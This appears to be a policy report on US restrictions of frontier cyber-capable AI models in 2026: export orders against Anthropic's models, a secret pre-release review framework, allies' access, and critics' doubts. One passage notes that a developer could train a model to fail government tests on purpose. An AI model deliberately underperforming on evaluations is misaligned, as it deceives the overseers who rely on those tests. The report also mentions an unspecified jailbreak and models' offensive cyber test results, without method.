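Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a prompt does not release controlled technology, because the user never sees the model's parameters, design or source code. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release.

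Distillation is probably the government's best answer. If a rival can rebuild part of a model from its responses, then providing the responses comes close to providing the model. The essay counters that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of software that machines run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code that programmers write and read. By the same logic, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make every response an export of the model.

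The comparison is good, though distillation at scale may be cheaper and more useful to a rival than decoding a program by hand. The comparison also doesn't help Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Those who worked directly with the parameters did have access to the technology, so the case for applying the order to them was stronger than the case for applying it to customers.

Another theory, which the essay credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, treats individual answers as the controlled technology. An answer might qualify if it helped someone build an item already under export control. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and no particular kind of answer, so Commerce would have had to write a different order to use this theory. Mayer Brown suggests that in future Commerce could publish the technical features that concern it as a temporary category on its control list, so that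 developers would know in advance which models need a licence.

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued the United States on 23 June in a case that might have settled some of these questions. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model. It asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside, arguing that the order exceeded the export control statute and the law on presidential emergency powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable's output counts as informational material, which the emergency powers law protects from such controls.

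The government lifted the controls a week later, and the case ended before any ruling on those arguments. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, says the case was dismissed after international access returned and cites a Law360 headline reporting that Legion dropped the suit. Commerce can therefore send another such letter on the same theory, and an affected company would have to argue the case from the beginning.

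### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI received a request from the government rather than an order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and gave access only to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and attributed it to the government's request.

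OpenAI went along with the limited release but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company. OpenAI described the release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

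The restricted period lasted about two weeks, the same head start assumed in the hospital calculation above. There was no export letter or legal deadline, and the framework Trump had ordered did not yet exist. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its best product overnight.

### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline and went over it with invited companies on 4 August, but chose not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who described those meetings to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and their description differs from the executive order in several places.

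| Question | Executive order | Framework, as Axios' sources described it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Who decides? | The NSA director sets the threshold | Officials from several offices take part in the review |
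| What about open-weight models? | No mention | Excluded |
| How does the government hold a model? | Under confidentiality and security requirements still to be written | In high-security environments, with limits on staff access and detailed logs |
| Can foreign governments be trusted partners? | No mention | Unclear |

The exclusion of open-weight models is hard to reconcile with the case for restriction. The argument about recall applies most strongly to these models, yet the government has chosen to review models that their developers can still withdraw. It may have judged that a voluntary scheme would not bind foreign developers anyway, or it may not have wanted to burden American developers who publish their models.

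According to the AI Now Institute, only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details. Officials encouraged them to submit models that are close to release rather than early versions. This gives the government a better idea of what customers will get but leaves less time to make changes before release.

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, the documents identifying the trusted partners, the government's legal authority and the terms on which companies join the order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

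On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found on the AI framework, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged discussion inside government. In early November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite the September agreement.

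There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, and a hostile intelligence service could learn which skills the NSA finds most worrying. The case for keeping the review procedure secret is much weaker, because publishing how long a review takes, who can become a trusted partner and how a developer can challenge a decision would not help anybody write an exploit.

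### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics of different political leanings think the voluntary scheme works as a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called the order a de facto involuntary regime of licensing and preapproval, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank aligned with the Democrats, made a similar argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, and that these powers together amount to licensing even though no single step does. He sees the export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

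The events of June and July support his account of how the process worked. A developer showed its model to the government, held back the launch at the government's request and went ahead once officials agreed. It is less certain that this is now the rule for every developer, because both cases date from before the framework existed and involve companies that were negotiating with the government over several things at once. If a developer released a covered model without first showing it to anyone and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary.

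Some critics suspect a different motive. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, questioned whether the model had seriously frightened officials and connected the shutdown to the administration's long feud with Anthropic. They had fallen out over the company's limits on military use of its models, and the Defense Department had tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The request to OpenAI is evidence against this as a full explanation, because OpenAI had recently signed a contract with the Defense Department and still had to delay its launch. OpenAI did get gentler treatment, but GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so a request was enough, whereas Fable was already in public use.

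Under a formal licensing system, developers would know the criteria and deadlines and could appeal a refusal. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the current approach a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in one company at a time without clear rules. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as typical of an administration that prefers broad executive discretion. Secrecy adds to the risk of abuse. Conner points out that the president could approve one company's model and block a competitor's, or give a political party early access as a trusted partner, without the public finding out.

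Few of these critics object to government review itself. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. Tech Policy Press accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, as governments already do with other technologies that have civilian and military uses. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. The main disagreement is therefore over who should write the rules and whether anyone can check how officials apply them. RANE goes further, warning that the restrictions could slow American developers and send sales to their Chinese rivals.

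Conner returned to the subject on 13 October in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions that remain unanswered, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to the other four members of the Five Eyes. Anthropic had British government testers examine Fable's safeguards before the launch, so a ban on sharing would end an existing practice.

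Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The president would have to disclose any use of this power, which the courts could review and Congress could overturn. Several senators have written to ask the administration for information about the framework, and members of Congress have introduced two early bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

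## Why the allies want guaranteed access or models of their own

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have no models of their own that match Mythos or Fable, so the American decisions of June also determined what their banks, hospitals and cyber agencies could use. Some allied politicians now want Washington to promise that defenders in friendly countries will keep their access. Others want models that no foreign government can switch off. The members of the G7, a group of seven large economies that includes Britain, Canada and the United States, intend to pursue both aims at once, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

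### Britain's request for an exemption

The British government spent the weekend after the order of 12 June lobbying the White House to restore its access. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Insiders expected Trump to lift the ban for everyone rather than favour one country, and the Commerce Department did so on 30 June. Britain regained access without any special status, so another such order could cut it off again.

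The immediate damage was probably small. Going by the dates in SC Media, Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order, and few organisations can have come to depend on it in that time. The Next Web describes British hospitals and financial firms that had built the model into their daily work, but Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, wrote more cautiously that hospitals were "piloting" it.

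The allies worried more about the next time, when they might have relied on a model for years. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the armed forces now use the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". He thought the United States had begun to use its AI as a weapon against traditional allies.

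### Why cutting off one partner can weaken the rest

The argument for guaranteed access starts from what the five countries already share. Their signals agencies exchange intelligence by default, so an intruder in a Canadian government network may find American secrets there. Their companies also buy software from one another. Suppose a hospital in Chicago runs a scan server made by a firm in Toronto. An American researcher with a strong model can find and report a flaw in the server, but the Toronto engineers have to write the patch, check that it breaks nothing and look for similar mistakes in the rest of their code. If they aren't allowed to use the model, they will do this more slowly, and the hospital will wait longer for its patch.

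Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made much the same case to G7 leaders in June. She called safe access to the best models a "mutual interest", because Europeans and Americans use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected (The National, 2026).

Anthropic was already acting on this reasoning. Its Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use Mythos models to search their own software for flaws. About 50 partners had access from early April and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. In early June the company announced it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Most of them provide critical infrastructure to other countries as well as their own, so the benefits should extend well beyond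 the participants.

TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, lists Australia, Canada and New Zealand among the countries in the expansion. Britain is not on that list, but the list was incomplete, and British government testers had worked with an earlier Mythos model that spring. But Glasswing admits organisations rather than countries, so a New Zealand power company could be a member while the country's cyber agency was not.

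Glasswing is also a poor guarantee of access, because Anthropic has to obey the US government. The European Union negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cyber security agency in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. On 1 July, after the ban had ended, a Commission spokesman was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about access.

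Later that month CNBC reported that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government does not approve AI releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. If CNBC's two sources are right, a Canadian bank needs approval from Washington as well as from the developer to join either programme.

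The US government could guarantee an ally's access only by limiting its own freedom to withdraw that access. It could write a standing exemption for named countries into its export rules, or promise several months' notice before any cut-off. A determined president could still end access, but either measure would give users such as hospitals time to change supplier.

### The security experts' letter

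American companies also had reasons to want the ban lifted. On 14 June a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

News reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) counted more than 50 on 15 June, and AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) counted more than 100 the next day. The Next Web counted more than 80. SC Media found 126 names, including at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security and a former chief responsible AI officer of the NSA.

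The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Like Anthropic, they thought the reported jailbreak offered little that other models did not, and they named Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, as one alternative. The ban therefore deprived defenders of a tool while attackers could still use close substitutes.

Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, objected that the letter's statements contradict each other. They are in some tension, because if the models are not unique, defenders can use the substitutes too. The letter is more convincing if read as claiming that the ban did defenders some harm and added almost no security. Korman also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Glasswing admits so few.

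The letter is evidence that people who protect American networks saw the ban as harmful to the United States. It is weak evidence about allies in particular, because the signatories wanted the models back for everyone. A government that accepted their argument would not need a list of friendly countries.

### The "trusted partners" talks at Évian

The G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the ban began. Three diplomats told Reuters that the leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban so they could use American frontier models (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Much of this discussion took place on the sidelines of the opening dinner, mainly with Lutnick. A second source said the partners might be countries or companies (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’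 access to cutting-edge US AI models*).

If Britain itself were a trusted partner, its government could decide which hospitals and water companies needed a model most. If only companies could qualify, American officials would make those decisions, and a small supplier they had never heard of would probably not get access.

French president Emmanuel Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). But the first exemptions went to US organisations (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access*), and once Commerce dropped the whole ban, the allies lost their most urgent reason to finish the negotiation.

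Bitter says press reports mentioned the trusted-partner programme after the summit. He quotes more modest commitments from the leaders, who agreed to share data, carry out impartial evaluations and use common standards for assessing AI models. They also asked a group of G7 cyber experts to improve information sharing.

Another drawback of the G7 for the Five Eyes is that Australia and New Zealand are not members. The ministers' meeting in Sydney ten weeks later included all five countries.

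### What the ministers agreed in Sydney

The Five Country Ministerial had discussed AI before 2026, but not access to it. The communiqués of the last three years compare as follows.

| | 2024 | London, September 2025 | Sydney, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI appears | First topic, with its own section | In passages on borders, child abuse and terrorism | Last topic, with its own section |
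| Main concerns | Disinformation, malware, extremist content, deepfakes and child abuse material | AI-generated child abuse material and use by terrorists | National security risks when malicious actors use AI |
| What ministers promised | To share information on national rules and shape international standards | No joint programme on AI | To work with industry, including on timely access to frontier models |
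| Scrutiny of particular models | None | None | Ministers "discussed" which characteristics might require it |

The Five Country Ministerial (2024) treated AI as a tool that criminals and propagandists might misuse. The Five Country Ministerial (2025) dropped the separate section on AI and gave more space to migration and drugs. The ministers' interest in AI fell after 2024 and returned after Mythos and the June ban, with a new concern about who can use the strongest models.

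The commitment to access is limited and vague. In the text from the Australian Department of Home Affairs, ministers promise to "deepen collaboration with industry" and give "enabling timely access to frontier models" as an example. They do not say that the United States will give its partners access, or whether the access is for governments, for companies that run power grids, or for any business that wants to buy it.

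"Timely" is also open to interpretation, so Britain and the US could both sign the sentence without agreeing on when access is due. The British might take it to mean before a model's public release, so that their testers can look for problems, while an American official might take it to mean as soon as the US government has finished its own review.

Markwayne Mullin, the American minister in Sydney, does not control export licences either, so although he could argue for the allies in Washington, he could not promise that the Commerce Department would never send another letter.

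The ministers committed to even less on scrutiny, because "discussed" does not bind anyone to a list. Even so, discussion is a sensible start, because if each government used different criteria, Australia could want extra tests for a model that Canada had already cleared. The ministers also exchanged lessons from national tabletop exercises on AI.

### What happened after Sydney

The commitment was first tested within a month. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It announced that the model was available only to "a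 set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to add partners at home and abroad.

The companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the Politico report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). British testers can examine a model after launch like any other customer, but the institute is most useful before launch, when the developer can still fix a weak safeguard without withdrawing a product from users.

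This was a setback for Britain, though it did not clearly breach the Sydney text. American officials wanted to go first but had not refused access permanently.

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that developers could again give the institute early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change. Britain's access was not guaranteed, since it was lost through an informal request and regained through informal persuasion.

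The closest thing to a published follow-up is the October partnership between Britain and Canada, which renews one from 2024. The two governments agreed to explore coordinated evaluations, develop compatible security standards and, according to the Cabinet Office, use "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reporting. The evaluations could lead to joint testing, but neither country makes the models that most need testing, so the testers would still depend on American developers to supply them.

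The five governments have published no list of model characteristics and no access agreement, but an alliance can obtain a model in other ways. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI gave NATO its most advanced cyber security AI in November, and that NATO staff built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with the company's help. This shows that an American developer can serve a whole alliance at once, although Australia and New Zealand are not NATO members.

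### The case for independent models

At Évian, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known argument for alternatives. He compared the shutdown to the financial crisis of 2008, when he was governor of the Bank of Canada, and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on one provider. In that crisis, banks that each looked safe failed together because they depended on the same few markets. Similarly, if every hospital uses the same model to monitor its network, a single decision in Washington can leave them all unprotected at once.

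"Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, but it would be a mistake to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify". His argument is stronger than a complaint about Trump because it would hold under any president. The US government might have excellent reasons to withdraw a dangerous model, but a Canadian hospital that relied on it would still lose its defences.

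Allies also want their own models for secrecy, which matters especially to intelligence agencies. An agency that sends questions to an American company's model reveals something about what it is investigating. Five Eyes partners trust one another with a great deal, but each keeps some matters to itself. A model on its own computers would let an agency keep those matters private.

The money available for this is modest. Britain has a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to support home-grown developers, and The Next Web reports a separate £1 billion private effort to build AI infrastructure. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$2 billion, mostly for the computers that AI researchers and companies need, and later that year the government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses. Australia committed A$29.9 million in 2025 to an AI safety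 institute, which tests models but does not build them. New Zealand's 2025 AI strategy focuses on adopting other countries' models rather than developing its own. All these plans predate the June ban.

Developers rarely publish what a frontier model costs. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year and would exceed US$1 billion by 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted far steeper growth at the time, with runs of US$10 billion possible by about 2026. Besides the training run, developers must also pay for salaries, failed experiments and the computers that answer customers' questions.

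Even the lower figure is too much for the British fund, which is worth about US$650 million. If a competitive training run costs US$1 billion this year and the price rises 2.4-fold annually, keeping up for three years would cost about US$9.2 billion (1 + 2.4 + 5.8) in training runs alone. The British fund would cover 7% of that. Canada's C$2 billion, about US$1.5 billion, would cover 16% and leave nothing for the researchers it was meant to support.

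The comparison is a little unfair, since neither government was trying to train a rival to Mythos. The funding looks more adequate for a narrower aim, such as adapting an existing model to search government software for flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate found that mid-tier models can match a top model when the software around them is good, which suggests that such a project might work. It would not give an ally the newest capabilities, but the ally would still have a model to use if the newest one became unavailable.

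### Several suppliers, open weights and hosting at home

Most organisations cannot wait for a national model, and they have cheaper ways to reduce the risk. The simplest is to use more than one supplier, though this helps less if the suppliers can fail at the same time.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that on the day of an attack each supplier has a 5% chance of being unavailable for reasons of its own. Suppose there is also a 3% chance that Washington has restricted every American model the hospital could use. With *n* American suppliers, the chance that the hospital has no model is:

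0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05^n

| The hospital's suppliers | Chance of having no model |
|---|---|
| One American | 7.9% |
| Two American | 3.2% |
| Three American | 3.0% |
| One American, and one beyond Washington's reach | 0.4% |

A second American supplier removes more than half of the risk, but a third hardly helps because the remaining risk is a government restriction. A supplier outside American control reduces the risk much more, even if it is no more reliable than the others.

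An ally should expect the newest models from different American developers to face restrictions at about the same time. The June ban covered only two Anthropic models, so an ally with OpenAI as a second supplier could still have used GPT-5.5, which remained available throughout. But within two weeks OpenAI had limited its next model at the administration's request. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said OpenAI had been working with officials on that release since before the Anthropic ban, so the government's interest was never confined to one company or one jailbreak.

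Open-weight models avoid the problem, because nobody can recall them. Stamos said in June that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of such models. The US review exempts open-weight models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so it would not delay one from an American developer. However, users have to provide the computers and the staff to run the model safely. Some of the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, which makes them an awkward choice for an agency that monitors China.

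A government can also ask an American developer to install a closed model in a data centre in the government's own country. Sensitive questions then stay in the country, and the model keeps working if a cable fails or an account is closed. But home hosting protects less against a US ban than it seems to. Lawyers doubt that answering a foreigner's question over the internet counts as an export, but sending a model's parameters to a computer in Sydney clearly does. Australia would gain physical control of the model but give the US government a stronger legal basis for restricting it. Australia would also need the developer's cooperation for every update, and an old copy soon loses much of its value because the field moves so quickly.

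The German Marshall Fund, an American foundation that works on transatlantic relations, considers full technological independence neither achievable nor practical. It expects Europe to move national security data gradually to home-grown systems while businesses keep using American ones. The same division would suit America's four Five Eyes partners, because it would put their limited money where losing access to American systems would do the most harm.

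### The American reply

The Trump administration has a coherent answer to these complaints. A senior official explained the September request to Politico: "Because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

Each additional organisation with a powerful model is another place from which somebody could steal access or leak a newly found flaw. The United States has an enormous number of networks to protect and is a frequent target, so its government has good reason to want the worst flaws fixed before more organisations get access. This argument for waiting is persuasive if the delay is short, but less so when the partner is a government testing institute, because British testers may find a weakness that the Americans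 missed, and both countries benefit if they find it early.

The administration also wants allies to contribute more. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the White House now values partners for how they can help the United States win the AI race. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," Trump told Axios. He criticised Europe for losing its way entrepreneurially, and Britain for leaving North Sea energy untapped. The strongest form of the complaint is that the allies want equal access to models that American companies took the risk of developing, but decline to build the power stations and data centres that would let them share the burden.

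Contributing may not earn an ally access. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, in the same weeks that Washington was blocking them from the strongest models. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments were concluding they should work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't". If the United States wants contributions, it would do better to publish what an ally must contribute to get access, so that each ally could decide whether to do so.

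### Unequal bargaining power

Britain is better placed than the other three partners to press Washington. Its AI Security Institute is the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Bloomberg, and American developers have valued its tests enough to submit models voluntarily. Britain will also hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has pledged to use it to pursue common safety standards. Britain did not get an exemption in June despite these advantages, but they may help explain why the September request lasted only a few weeks.

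Canada belongs to the G7 and NATO with the United States and has its own language model developer. Carney signed an international call for control of frontier models in September, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of like-minded ministers the same month. The Canadian and American economies are closely tied, so a weakness in a shared power grid or bank would hurt both countries, but Canada would suffer more from a quarrel.

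Australia belongs to neither group. It offers the United States mostly military and geographical advantages, including the joint intelligence base at Pine Gap in the central desert. These are valuable to the Americans but hard to use as leverage in a dispute about software, because Australia relies on the same intelligence and would be threatening its own security. New Zealand has the least to trade and would struggle to get an arrangement by itself. It benefits from any arrangement that covers all five countries, so it has the most to gain from turning the Sydney wording into a firm commitment.

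Some countries outside the alliance have more bargaining power. The German Marshall Fund singles out Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea for their roles in making chips and chipmaking machines, and argues that no credible system of export controls on frontier AI can work without such partners. The Dutch government can affect how many advanced chips the world produces. New Zealand has exchanged secrets with Washington for some 70 years but has nothing comparable to offer in AI negotiations.

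## Why critics call the alarm overstated or too narrow

People arguing over access assume that frontier models are dangerous enough to ration, and that the danger comes from the people who use them. Some security researchers and civil libertarians doubt that the models are that dangerous. They think officials and AI companies exaggerate how much the models change, and that both gain from doing so. Other critics, who fear losing control of AI, think a model could do great harm without any malicious user.

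### Thin evidence and familiar advice

The six agency heads gave no source for their June forecast and, as CyberScoop noted, did not point to classified evidence. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) quotes another complaint, from the Financial Times, that the agencies had outlined "an arms race between targets and adversaries" without making clear what governments themselves were doing. The agencies recommended five actions, all for the organisations that might be attacked.

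The agencies had better evidence than they showed. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre says it uses frontier models itself and works with vendors who have tested them. When the British government sent businesses a similar warning in April, it cited tests by its AI Security Institute, according to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*. The institute had found Claude Mythos "more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed", but said its test networks were easier to break into than real ones. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the British cyber agency, praised the institute for bringing realism to the debate. He compared Mythos to a striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper. The criticism is fair, but the June signatories could easily have avoided it by citing the same tests.

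The complaint about old advice is weaker. Security expert Bruce Schneier agrees that professionals have recommended these measures for decades. In Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), he recalls a 1998 hearing at which hackers told US senators they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. But he found the Five Eyes statement more measured than the headlines about it and called its advice "excellent". Repeating the advice is reasonable if a hospital still runs a server that nobody can patch, especially if that server is now easier to attack.

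Sceptics also point to earlier warnings. In 2010 The Economist illustrated cyber war with a city skyline under attack, and Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, later warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". Martin (2025) notes in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* that no such global catastrophe had happened, but asks whether AI could change that. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that this language distracts from practical work. The June statement mostly avoids this problem by concentrating on practical work.

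The June statement's timetable is harder to defend. The British agency separately expects attackers to use AI against known flaws in old technology, at scale and across critical national infrastructure, by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Both forecasts could be right, since a capability can exist well before many attackers use it. But a water company would budget differently for a threat expected in 2028 than for one expected this winter, and the June statement does not help it decide which to plan for.

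### Whether AI is making attacks faster

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, doubts that AI explains the speed of current attacks. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he points out that infections by SQL Slammer, a worm released in 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds without AI. He also cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike on breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another or gain greater privileges. The average had been falling since before ChatGPT's launch and reached 29 minutes in 2025. Hutchins has spent years studying criminals' own systems, and says most of them buy ready-made hacking services because these are cheaper and work better than anything they could build with AI.

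Hutchins also thinks AI is the wrong remedy. Suppose the hospital's staff need 30 minutes to cut off a compromised computer. Even if an AI tool detects the intruder instantly, the average human attacker will succeed a minute before the computer is cut off. Hutchins would rather the hospital stopped leaving passwords that grant broad access where an intruder can find them.

His main target is companies that sell AI defences, and he would accept most of the agencies' list. He disagrees with them about how much difference AI has made and whether defenders need it. Part of his case is out of date. He cites British tests from April in which Claude Mythos completed the simulated attack in three of ten attempts, at an estimated $8,000 to $42,000 per success. Newer models have since got through harder test networks. His breakout figures also start when the intruder is already inside, whereas the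 agencies worry most about how quickly attackers find and exploit flaws.

### Taking the companies' word for it

Anthropic announced Mythos in April with impressive examples, including a flaw that had survived for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD. Schneier and David Lie called these examples a "highlight reel" in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* and wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that did not exist.

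The missing false positive rate matters because, when flaws are rare, even a low rate can produce more false reports than correct ones. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, of which 100 contain a serious flaw. A model that finds 90 of the flaws but wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions produces 90 correct reports and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its reports are correct. Anthropic reported that outside reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but that figure does not show how many false reports the model produced before anyone selected the ones to review.

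This objection is weaker, though, when a model can build and run an exploit, because it can then weed out many of its own false alarms. Mozilla also made 271 fixes, and it had no reason to repair flaws that weren't real. But flyingpenguin's *cURL Toe to Toe With Mythos* reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data transfer tool curl, saw "no evidence" that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Curl may not be typical, because its developers had already searched its code thoroughly with other tools.

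In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier argues that many smaller models are just as capable as Mythos. If he is right, Anthropic has exaggerated the importance of its product, but more people can attack a hospital than its announcement implied. His argument is therefore not reassuring, although he is often counted among those who think the alarm is overblown. It weakens the case for restricting one company's model but not the agencies' case for better defences.

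Schneier and Lie want independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures. These measures would also help governments. The June order against Anthropic relied on a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and CyberScoop found that older models could already do what Amazon described.

### Who gains from the alarm

Security vendors gain most directly from the alarm. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes an executive at Absolute Security, which sells cyber resilience products, who warned that Britain was "sleepwalking" into trouble without "AI-powered cyber resilience strategies".

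The agencies' history makes people suspicious of them. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the NSA and GCHQ were collecting communications in bulk. The American Civil Liberties Union persuaded a US appeals court in 2015 that the NSA's collection of phone records went beyond what Congress had authorised. In 2021 Big Brother Watch, Liberty and other groups won a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights that Britain's bulk interception had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. Neither case concerned AI, but both give people reason to ask what else an agency might do with a new security tool.

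Berger reports that civil libertarians have long worried that governments could use tools for detecting foreign intruders against journalists and dissidents. The worry is technically sound, because software that flags a hospital account for downloading an unusual number of files will catch a nurse collecting evidence of malpractice as well as a spy. Paul Gregoire, an Australian journalist, wrote in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Five Eyes Alliance Declares AI Is the Best Way* (2026) that the agencies had "somewhat conveniently" found that the answer to AI was more AI. He noted that Australia's federal police commissioner wanted chatbots to search online for people who radicalise children, and planned to raise the idea at a Five Eyes police meeting.

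The American executive order is better evidence of a grab for power than the June statement, whose signatories asked for neither new powers nor money. The order gives the NSA's director control of the threshold and gives the government a head start. The NSA also has a record of keeping useful software flaws secret. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said WannaCry spread using an exploit stolen from the agency, and he criticised governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities. An agency with an interest in keeping flaws secret may judge the danger correctly, but it needs outside scrutiny.

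### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI can cause harm and argue about how governments should respond. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods.

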